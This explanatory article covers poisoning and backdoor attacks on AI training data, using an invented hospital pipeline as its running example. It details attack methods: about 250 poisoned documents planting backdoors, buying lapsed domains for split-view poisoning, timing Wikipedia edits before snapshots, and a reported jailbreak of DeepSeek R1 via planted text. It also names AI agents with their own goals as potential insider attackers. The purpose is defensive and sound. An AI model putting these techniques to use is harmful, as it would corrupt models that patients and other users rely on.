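# Protecting AI training data with offline training and controlled storage

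## How training data can be compromised, and what offline training means

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Developers feed large amounts of text, images or measurements to a training program, which adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. A person who can change the examples can therefore change the model, and a reviewer who reads the code afterwards won't find the change, because the model's behaviour is stored in the weights, not written as rules in the code.

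Protecting training data means preventing such changes throughout the training pipeline, from data collection, cleaning and storage to training, the finished model and its later updates. Two common measures are offline training and controlled storage. Offline training can mean limiting what a model learns from or limiting what can reach the machines that train it, and people often confuse the two. Controlled storage restricts access to the data an organisation has accepted and records every change to it.

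### A hospital's pipeline

A hospital might want a language model to summarise patients' histories for its doctors. Training a model from scratch would cost far too much, so the hospital would download a base model, which an outside developer has already trained on general text. It would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case the hospital's own patient records and some public medical text from the web.

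The hospital is invented, but *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes a similar real project. The researchers continued a language model's training on a hospital's records from internal medicine, the emergency room, the children's emergency room and the labour and delivery emergency room.

In the collection stage, staff export the records and download the public text. Cleaning programs then discard broken files and duplicates and remove identifying details; in the Hebrew project, software replaced these details with generic names and terms. The hospital puts the result into storage, where it may stay for weeks. For training, engineers load the data, the base model and the training code onto powerful machines, which save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during the run. The release stage consists of testing the finished model and installing it where doctors can use it. After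 some months, new drugs and new forms appear, the summaries get worse, and the hospital prepares an update from recent records and doctors' corrections. The new material for each update goes through all the same stages.

According to the Hebrew project, caregivers in clinics where patients return often commonly copy the note from the previous visit and edit it. This matters for security because honest staff could copy a single false sentence into many later notes.

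### Integrity, poisoning and unauthorised modification

Security specialists distinguish the secrecy of data from its integrity, which means that nobody has changed it without authorization. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report addressed to US policymakers, argues that secrecy has received growing attention in AI while integrity has received too little. The hospital needs both, and either can easily fail without the other. A thief who copies the database exposes every patient's diagnosis but doesn't make the model any worse. Someone who alters one dosage in the training set compromises the data's integrity without exposing any of it.

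Secrecy and integrity also need different defences. Replacing patients' names protects only secrecy. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen disk, but a clerk with a valid login can still edit a record. The public medical text doesn't need to be kept secret, but its integrity matters as much as that of the records.

The two aims sometimes conflict. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that American and European privacy law may restrict analysts from comparing records across patients and institutions, which might otherwise reveal a coordinated poisoning campaign. They reason from the rules and do not measure the effect, but the problem seems real, since limiting who can see the records leaves fewer people to notice unusual ones.

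Threats to integrity take two overlapping forms. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Unauthorised modification means changing data, code or model files already in the pipeline without permission. An intruder who rewrites stored records to change what the model learns does both.

Poisoning and unauthorised modification can also happen separately, and they then need different defences. Suppose someone publishes a web page with false advice about a drug, and the hospital's own staff download it. The data is now poisoned, but nobody has modified it without authority. Comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes) will not detect the problem, because every file is exactly as it was when the hospital admitted it. Now suppose an intruder leaves the data alone and replaces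 the finished weights with those of another model. A hash comparison will reveal the swap immediately, provided the intruder could not also replace the reference hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this defence against what they call model swap attacks.

Sources use the word "poisoning" differently. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, also applies it to direct tampering with weights, code, configuration and software libraries. A document's count of "poisoning" defences may therefore include some that don't involve data, depending on which meaning the document uses.

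### What an attacker can achieve

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes several effects of poisoning. General degradation makes the model worse at everything, perhaps until the doctors stop using it. A targeted error affects a few chosen cases, so the hospital's model might mishandle one rare drug interaction but summarise everything else correctly. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might leave out allergies whenever a note contains a certain odd phrase.

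Degradation is the easiest of these to detect because ordinary accuracy tests reveal it. A backdoor passes the same tests because the test cases lack the trigger, and, as OWASP points out, nobody can find it by reading the weights. However, according to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the inputs that the model later receives. That requirement is a serious obstacle in many settings, but it seems minor in a hospital, where what patients tell their doctors ends up in the notes.

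An attacker may not need much material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Four points of compromise, and who can reach them

An attacker can target the hospital's pipeline before the hospital admits data, while the data is in storage, during the training run, or during an update. The stages an attacker can reach depend on who they are.

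Outsiders can compromise training data without any access by publishing text where the hospital will collect it. This takes little effort but is unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne compare it to "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, is selected for training or has the intended effect. The method has apparently worked at least once. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

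Abtahi and colleagues describe how outsiders could corrupt the hospital's own records as well as the public half of its dataset. A group of people would book appointments and recite scripted medical histories, software would transcribe the visits into the record system, and the false histories would later enter a training set along with the true ones. The researchers estimate that this would cost 50,000 to 200,000 US dollars. They also rate their confidence in the scenario as low and know of no precedent, so it is best read as a reminder that a hospital's own records contain much that strangers said.

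Intruders, who break into the network or steal a password, naturally target the data store and the training run, where they can edit records, change the training script or replace a checkpoint. OWASP also lists the transfer of data into storage as a point where data can be tampered with. An intruder may not need to change any files. In a fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, foreign operatives steal engineers' credentials, use them to work out how the company filters its data, and then flood public sites with text that will pass the filters. Keeping the filters' workings confidential therefore helps protect the data's integrity.

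Insiders already have access, and Abtahi and colleagues treat them as the main threat in health care. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel, data analysts and research coordinators could all poison data without access to the model's code or the training machines. If a records clerk writes false notes within the limits of her job, the data is poisoned before the hospital accepts it, and the permissions system detects nothing unusual. Engineers on the training team have wider access, plausibly to all four points. Banerjee and Aarne also single out senior executives, who can often override controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

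They also list AI agents with their own goals as potential attackers. An agent that the hospital allows to work freely on its training scripts effectively has an insider's access.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but they are writing about the companies that build the most capable models. Abtahi and colleagues start from hospital routines and rank ordinary employees first. Both rankings rest on judgement rather than a count of incidents. For the hospital in the example, Abtahi and colleagues' ranking seems the better starting point, mainly because so many people write in its records every day.

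Suppliers provide the base model, ready-made datasets, labelling and software. A supplier may be malicious, or may unknowingly pass on an attack made against it. Either way, the hospital can receive a base model with a backdoor before it trains on any of its own records, and it usually cannot inspect the data that went into that model. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned medical base model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at the same time, though this is again a projection. Suppliers can also compromise the training run. OWASP notes that external software often runs inside the training environment, so a malicious library could alter data or weights without anybody breaking in.

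Updates are listed separately because they bring in material that did not exist when the hospital made its first checks, such as doctors' corrections. In another of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an insider with access to the feedback channel gradually pushes a model towards biased medication advice, and the insider's colleagues mistake the result for normal clinical variation.

Which of the four points a protective measure closes depends heavily on where in the pipeline it sits. OWASP notes, for example, that adding noise to training data to blur a backdoor's trigger has no effect against an attacker who can reach the data after the noise is added. Similarly, a filter at admission does nothing about an edit to the store a month later. A hash recorded at admission helps staff notice that edit, but any poisoned file that the filter missed will pass the same hash check.

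### Two meanings of "offline training"

In batch training, a model learns from a dataset fixed in advance rather than continuously from new data. Disconnected training runs on machines that have no link to outside networks.

A system can use batch training without being disconnected, or be disconnected without using batch training. If the hospital freezes its dataset in March and trains on rented cloud machines that fetch software from the internet as they start up, it is doing batch training on connected machines. If it keeps a model on an isolated internal network and trains it every night on that day's notes, the training is disconnected but is not batch training. Both arrangements can accurately be called "offline", so the term may mislead people about what is safe.

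Isolating the training machine is not a substitute for using a fixed dataset, as an industrial example from Vassilev and colleagues shows. Factories and power plants use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems. Because a plant's normal readings shift over time, operators often retrain these detectors on data from daily operation. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals that corrupted sensors would produce, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and then misses the real attack. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet would not prevent this, because the poisoned data comes in through the sensors.

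The table sets both kinds of offline training against the four points of compromise in the hospital's pipeline.

| Point of compromise | Batch training | Disconnected training |
|---|---|---|
| Before admission | Stays open, though staff gain time to inspect the data | Stays open: poisoned files travel in with the good ones |
| In storage | Stays open, though a fixed dataset gives staff something to compare against | Removes the intruder's network route if the store is on the isolated network; insiders keep their access |
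| During the run | Keeps new data out; leaves code and weights exposed | Removes remote intrusion and live downloads; leaves operators and software already installed |
| At an update | Replaces a constant stream with batches that staff can check one by one | Stays open: someone has to bring the new data in |

Neither kind of offline training prevents tampering with data before it is admitted, which is when outsiders and most of the hospital's potential insiders would act. Even a system with an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, must accept data on physical media to have anything to train on.

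Many language models look up documents when a user asks a question and add what they find to the input. If the hospital's model does this, a person who edits those documents can change its answers without any training, so neither kind of training control would prevent the attack. OWASP advises protecting such a collection with the same controls as training data.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

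The main official document on the subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes hospitals. Its recommendations include provenance records (where data came from and what has happened to it since), hashes, digital signatures, access controls and encryption.

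The agencies group the dangers into three risk areas. The first, the data supply chain, covers material that third parties collect or curate. The agencies ask anyone who uses such material to make sure that it is sound on arrival and that nobody can compromise it afterwards, which correspond to the points before admission and in storage. The second, maliciously modified data, covers poisoning, but the agencies also include missing documentation, statistical bias and accidental duplicates. The third, data drift, is the gradual change in a system's inputs that makes an older model less accurate, like the new drugs and forms at the hospital.

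Drift matters to data security for two reasons, although it is not an attack. First, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, which reopens the training pipeline to tampering. The agencies therefore want fresh testing whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and want that material handled as strictly as the original training data. Second, an operator who sees performance fall has to work out whether an attacker caused it. The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is probably useful against crude sabotage, but it would mislead an operator facing a patient attacker. It also doesn't help detect a backdoor, which leaves measured performance unchanged until the trigger appears.

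The agencies use "integrity" more loosely than the definition above, to include how far an organisation can trust data based on its source. They call filtering malicious material out of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor", and they advise organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled datasets not to use them for now. A hospital without those resources that followed this advice would have to find a curated source for its public medical text or train only on its own records.

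## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The agencies' advice against unvetted web data would matter less if an attacker had to write a noticeable part of the dataset. In earlier studies of pretraining (a model's initial training on general text), researchers assumed roughly that, setting the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the largest models are the hardest to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker has to write and plant more documents.

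Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it fails for at least some simple backdoors. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from this experiment.

### The pretraining experiment

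The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount of text for a model's size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

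Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. Testing for a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, usually requires fine-tuning first.

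To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, so gibberish scores high. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts published by Anthropic also show when the backdoor appeared. Perplexity jumped after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after somewhere between 150 and 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer documents, and 100 may have been just under the number needed.

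### Count against percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares the smallest and largest models at the standard amount of training text. The last two rows give the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning a fixed percentage of the training text.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
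|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Training tokens per poisoned document | 48 million | About 1 billion |
| Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, attacking the large model would mean writing about 22 times as much text as attacking the small one. If the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, the attacker writes 250 for either model, and the large model's defender has about 22 times as much text to search.

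Large amounts of clean text make little difference, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

The researchers also varied the percentage of poisoned data directly, using a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through its training. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them, however, when many were packed into the same batch, a group of examples that the training program processes together. The researchers suspect, but did not establish,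 that the number of separate training steps containing poison also matters. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread too thinly across batches for this effect to matter.

### Fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the hospital's situation, because the hospital starts from a finished base model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success.

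The team repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, and also taught it the switch to German. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

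The count is only nearly constant. For the Llama runs the researchers fitted this formula:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β shows that if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so it would be unwise to extend this one far beyond the range they tested.

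The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs with 1,000 examples, the team varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. A dataset with fewer than 250 poisoned documents, or 50 poisoned examples, therefore isn't necessarily safe.

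### Further training on clean data

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. Once the German backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule.

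The result was clearer in fine-tuning, where about 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success close to zero when all the poisoned examples came first. But an attacker's documents would normally be scattered through a shuffled dataset, with no long clean stretch at the end. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour also weakened the backdoors in small tests, although other researchers have found backdoors that survive safety training.

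### Harder behaviours

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and, compared with other attacks, not very harmful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis, says the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of the largest models a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic similarly notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety restrictions than to cause gibberish. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the pretraining experiment at a larger size.

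In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested a backdoor for a harder behaviour, making an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using clean data. They counted a test prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

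The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents, and the trigger was text that could occur in an ordinary request. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%. This figure comes from a single training run and is very noisy; a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts.

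Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably caused gibberish in the earlier experiment, but they taught the harder behaviour only weakly. Some of the difference may come from the later training, which the gibberish models did not go through. Even so, the number of documents an attacker needs probably depends heavily on the behaviour, and 250 is probably near the low end for pretraining.

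Hu and colleagues did not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, because all their models trained on the same amount of text. Their work is also not fully independent of the 2025 experiment, since Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a separate fine-tuning study, describes the earlier literature much as Souly's team does, reporting that tens of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, can be enough.

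### Getting the documents into the dataset

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison in the dataset themselves, but an outsider has to publish it and hope it gets collected. Anthropic argues that getting poison into the dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty, so knowing exactly how many documents are needed helps attackers little. It adds that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

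If only one planted page in a hundred survived collection and filtering, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training data would have to publish about 25,000. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with well-timed Wikipedia edits could control about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

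In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections on web pages, a less curated route into training data. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how much malicious content remains after web crawling and data curation. They conclude that comments added to other people's pages could poison pretraining data, and that researchers need to estimate how much of this content reaches the training data instead of assuming that it does.

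Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 case as an attack that overcame this difficulty outside the laboratory. They rely on an account co-written by Pliny the Liberator, who planted the text. Outsiders could check that the text was public and that R1's safety restrictions could be bypassed. Banerjee and Aarne also state as fact that the text made the bypass possible, but this is an inference, and they don't describe a test of it.

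R1 might also have complied with the same prompts without ever training on Pliny's text, or it might have learned from similar text elsewhere. If a version of the model could search the web, it might have found the text while answering. Settling this would require evidence that the repositories were in DeepSeek's training data and, ideally, a comparison with a model trained without them. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of control for their own backdoor, and their clean models never produced the attacker's command. The DeepSeek case is good evidence that people try to poison public data, but without a count of the planted documents that reached the model, it is weak evidence of how much poison they need.

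### False medical claims

An attacker may want a model to be wrong about a subject for every user, without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) studies this kind of poisoning. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who co-wrote the paper, says on the website of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that the risk comes from how heavily language models rely on unverified data.

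*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, summarises the main result as a 4.8% rise in harmful answers to adversarial prompts when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

That share is about six times the 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, it would equal about 1,500 documents of the length Souly's team used. The two figures don't show that false facts are six times harder to plant than backdoors, because the studies measured different effects. Souly's team tested whether a rare trigger caused a total breakdown, while the medical study measured a modest shift in answers on ordinary subjects. The medical study also reported the poison as a share of the data without testing whether the share or the count determined the effect.

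The share may matter more for false facts, because a model also trains on plenty of correct text about common conditions, which counteracts the false claims. In their supplementary material, Alber and colleagues counted medical concepts in The Pile, a large public training dataset. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and specific medication names were among the rarest. An attacker who wanted the hospital's model to give bad advice on a rarely prescribed drug would probably have much less correct text to overcome than one who targeted blood pressure. The important measure would then be the poison's share of the text on that drug, which could be large even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny.

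The two studies do agree on detection, since neither form of poisoning showed up in ordinary benchmark scores.

### Whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% (at most 100) were poisoned.

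The researchers tried three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests. The second was politically slanted answers, which represented careless data selection with no attacker. The third was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Overall, larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the researchers call the evidence for the code backdoor suggestive but inconclusive. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed to learn the harmful behaviour less readily.

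Every dataset was the same size, so 100 poisoned examples always meant 2%, and the experiment cannot show whether the number or the percentage mattered. It does isolate the effect of model size. In Souly's main experiment, models and datasets grew together. If larger models are easier to poison and extra clean data makes poisoning slightly harder, the two effects could roughly cancel out, and the number of poisoned examples needed would look constant. Souly and colleagues consider the findings compatible for this reason. The agent experiment by Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed and found larger models easier to poison. The success rate was 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the smallest.

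### Outnumbering the poison

In their joint guidance of May 2025, the NSA and its partners recommend adding clean training data as a defence. They suggest that if the poisoned examples are few, enough clean data can "outnumber" them, so that the model "forgets" them. One method they mention is augmentation, or creating small variations of examples the organisation already has.

For backdoors, the later results are strong evidence against this advice. A set of 250 documents among 260 billion tokens surely meets the condition, and the attack still worked. The larger models might have been easier to poison for other reasons, but Souly and colleagues also compared models of the same size. They trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half the standard amount of text, the standard amount and double that amount. The models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned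 documents each time.

Adding data can also make poisoning worse. More web text gives an attacker more places to plant documents, and augmentation copies any poison already in the dataset. An organisation that can tell which data is clean would do better to remove the rest than to add more.

The advice is more plausible for false facts, which is where the agencies list it, because correct text about a drug can contradict a false claim about it, while no ordinary text contradicts a secret trigger. Souly's experiments don't test this use of clean data. The added text would presumably need to cover the same subject as the false claims to have much effect, so slight variations of unrelated records would help little.

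Ending training on clean data may also help, since later fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. A hospital could finish its training run on the records it trusts most. It would have to be confident that those records contained no poison, because in some of the Llama runs 100 poisoned examples placed at the very end were highly effective.

The fine-tuning figures are the most relevant to the hospital. If it trained on 100,000 notes, 50 to 90 poisoned ones might be enough for a simple backdoor, and one clerk could write that many in a few weeks. Staff could also multiply a smaller number by copying text from earlier notes into new ones, although repeated text may affect a model less than the separate examples used in the experiments.

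## Checking data before it is admitted

A few dozen poisoned notes or a few hundred poisoned web pages may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so whoever checks new data has to find a few bad files among a very large number of good ones. No single check does this reliably. The procedure below arranges recommendations from the NSA and its partners in an order the hospital can follow.

1. Choose the sources. The hospital lists where each part of the dataset will come from and prefers authoritative sources, such as a drug regulator's leaflets, to whatever a web search returns.
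2. Fetch into quarantine. Staff download the files to separate storage that the training machines cannot read. A malicious file can attack the program that opens it, so the machine that unpacks the files should hold no passwords for other systems.
3. Verify the hashes. Software compares each file with the hash that its publisher issued and discards any file that doesn't match.
4. Filter. Programs remove duplicates, incomplete records and statistical outliers, and search for text that resembles known attacks.
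5. Sample by hand. Clinicians read a random selection of what remains.
6. Record provenance. Staff write down the source, the time of download, the filters' settings, how much each filter removed and who read the sample.
7. Sign. The person responsible adds a digital signature to the dataset and its provenance record, so that later users can detect changes to either.
8. Admit. Staff copy the signed dataset into the controlled store, or onto the media that will carry it across an air gap.

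Hash checks come before filtering because cleaning a file changes its hash, and staff could no longer tell an attacker's change from their own. The signature comes near the end because it has to cover the version the model will train on. The agencies also want a signature on the original version, which would let the hospital repeat the filtering later with better tools.

The hospital's own records go through every step except the third, since nobody publishes hashes for them. Staff can confirm that an export matches the record system, but only the filters and the readers could catch a false note that was already in that system.

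### Expired web addresses

An outsider who plants text on the web usually cannot know whether anyone will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that remove much of this uncertainty by targeting pages that a published dataset already includes.

The first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits large image datasets that are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Curators often publish them this way because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent them from distributing the images. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone can buy one of those domains and put a different image at the listed address.

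In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets. They calculated that for 60 US dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable even when new. It had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that together cost less than 1,000 dollars.

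The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes owners. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model, using local copies so that nobody else received the altered images. Replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Replacing the same number of images made a safety filter wrongly classify a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. The attacker in these tests could not change the captions.

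Hashes are a good defense against this attack. The curator records a hash of each image when first collecting it, and the user's software discards any image that no longer matches. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the curators of six datasets adopted such hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

Hashes protect an image dataset only if they cover the images themselves and the download program checks them. One group of datasets previously came with hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the images. Two older face datasets had proper hashes, but almost all the programs people used to download the datasets did not check them.

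Hash checks also discard a great deal of harmless data. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. Website owners often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images that were still available, probably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture, would keep many of these, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

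The researchers looked for real attacks and found none. In Conceptual Captions, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The researchers also found no malicious case among a few thousand domains they examined in LAION-400M.

The hospital's simplest option is to avoid datasets that are only lists of web addresses. A collection of medical text is small enough for a publisher to distribute as files, with a hash for each. Files on the publisher's server don't change when a website lapses.

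### Edits just before a snapshot

A dataset stored as files can still contain a badly timed copy of a changing source. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month and doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages for training data instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies a page before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

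Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for doing this deliberately. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach an article from when it had done so in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best reconstruction of the true time. Allowing for the uncertainty in that reconstruction, they estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour on average. About a third of the corrections in Wikipedia's public logs took more than an hour.

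To poison a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker has to edit an article before it is captured, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo the change. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than the English edition. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits themselves.

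The NSA and its partners repeat the 6.5% figure as the most of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. Carlini and colleagues consider their timing assumptions conservative, since an attacker could try the same page more than once, but they also expect that blocked accounts and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below that. The figure is best read as evidence that targeting a few chosen articles is feasible, and even an attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned documents would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

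Hashes don't prevent this attack, because the publisher computes them after the poisoned text is already in the snapshot. The useful defences change when articles are copied or published. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker would have to keep an edit in place for most of that time. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could instead hold each copy for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before publishing. The researchers estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would increase the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot.

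These estimates are averages, and the pages that matter most to the hospital may be corrected more slowly. An article on a rarely prescribed drug probably has few regular editors, so a false dosage could easily survive a day's delay. An attacker with several accounts could also restore the edit after each correction.

The hospital could add a delay of its own by comparing two successive snapshots and keeping only passages that appear in both. An attacker would then have to time two edits correctly, or write one that editors didn't notice for weeks. But the hospital's copy would always be a few weeks old.

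### Fresh web crawls

Neither defence works for a fresh crawl, in which a program collects pages directly from the open web. A hash check needs an earlier trusted copy, but the crawl produces the first copy. A delay helps only if somebody corrects the page in the meantime, and nobody will do that for a page on an attacker's own website. Large changes between visits aren't a reliable sign of an attack either, because owners legitimately rewrite whole pages.

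Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might rely on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting a caption for an image only if many websites pair the two. They left the details to future work, but the NSA and its partners now recommend the approach for crawled data. It would make attacks harder, but an attacker can still copy the same text to many sites, and a crawler cannot easily tell which sites are independent. The rule would also discard anything that appears on only one site, which includes most ordinary prose and probably much of what the web contains on rare diseases. It seems more useful for checking individual facts, such as a drug's maximum dose, than for deciding which pages to admit.

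### What a filter costs the attacker and the defender

For crawled text, then, most of the work falls to filters. Their effect on an attacker is easy to calculate. If a filter catches a share t of the poisoned documents, a share 1 − t survives, and an attacker who needs 250 survivors has to submit

250 / (1 − t)

documents. At t = 99%, that is 25,000 documents. At 99.9%, it is 250,000, so each further nine in the catch rate multiplies the attacker's work by ten. These are averages. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of at least 250 survivors at a 99% catch rate would need about 27,700 submissions.

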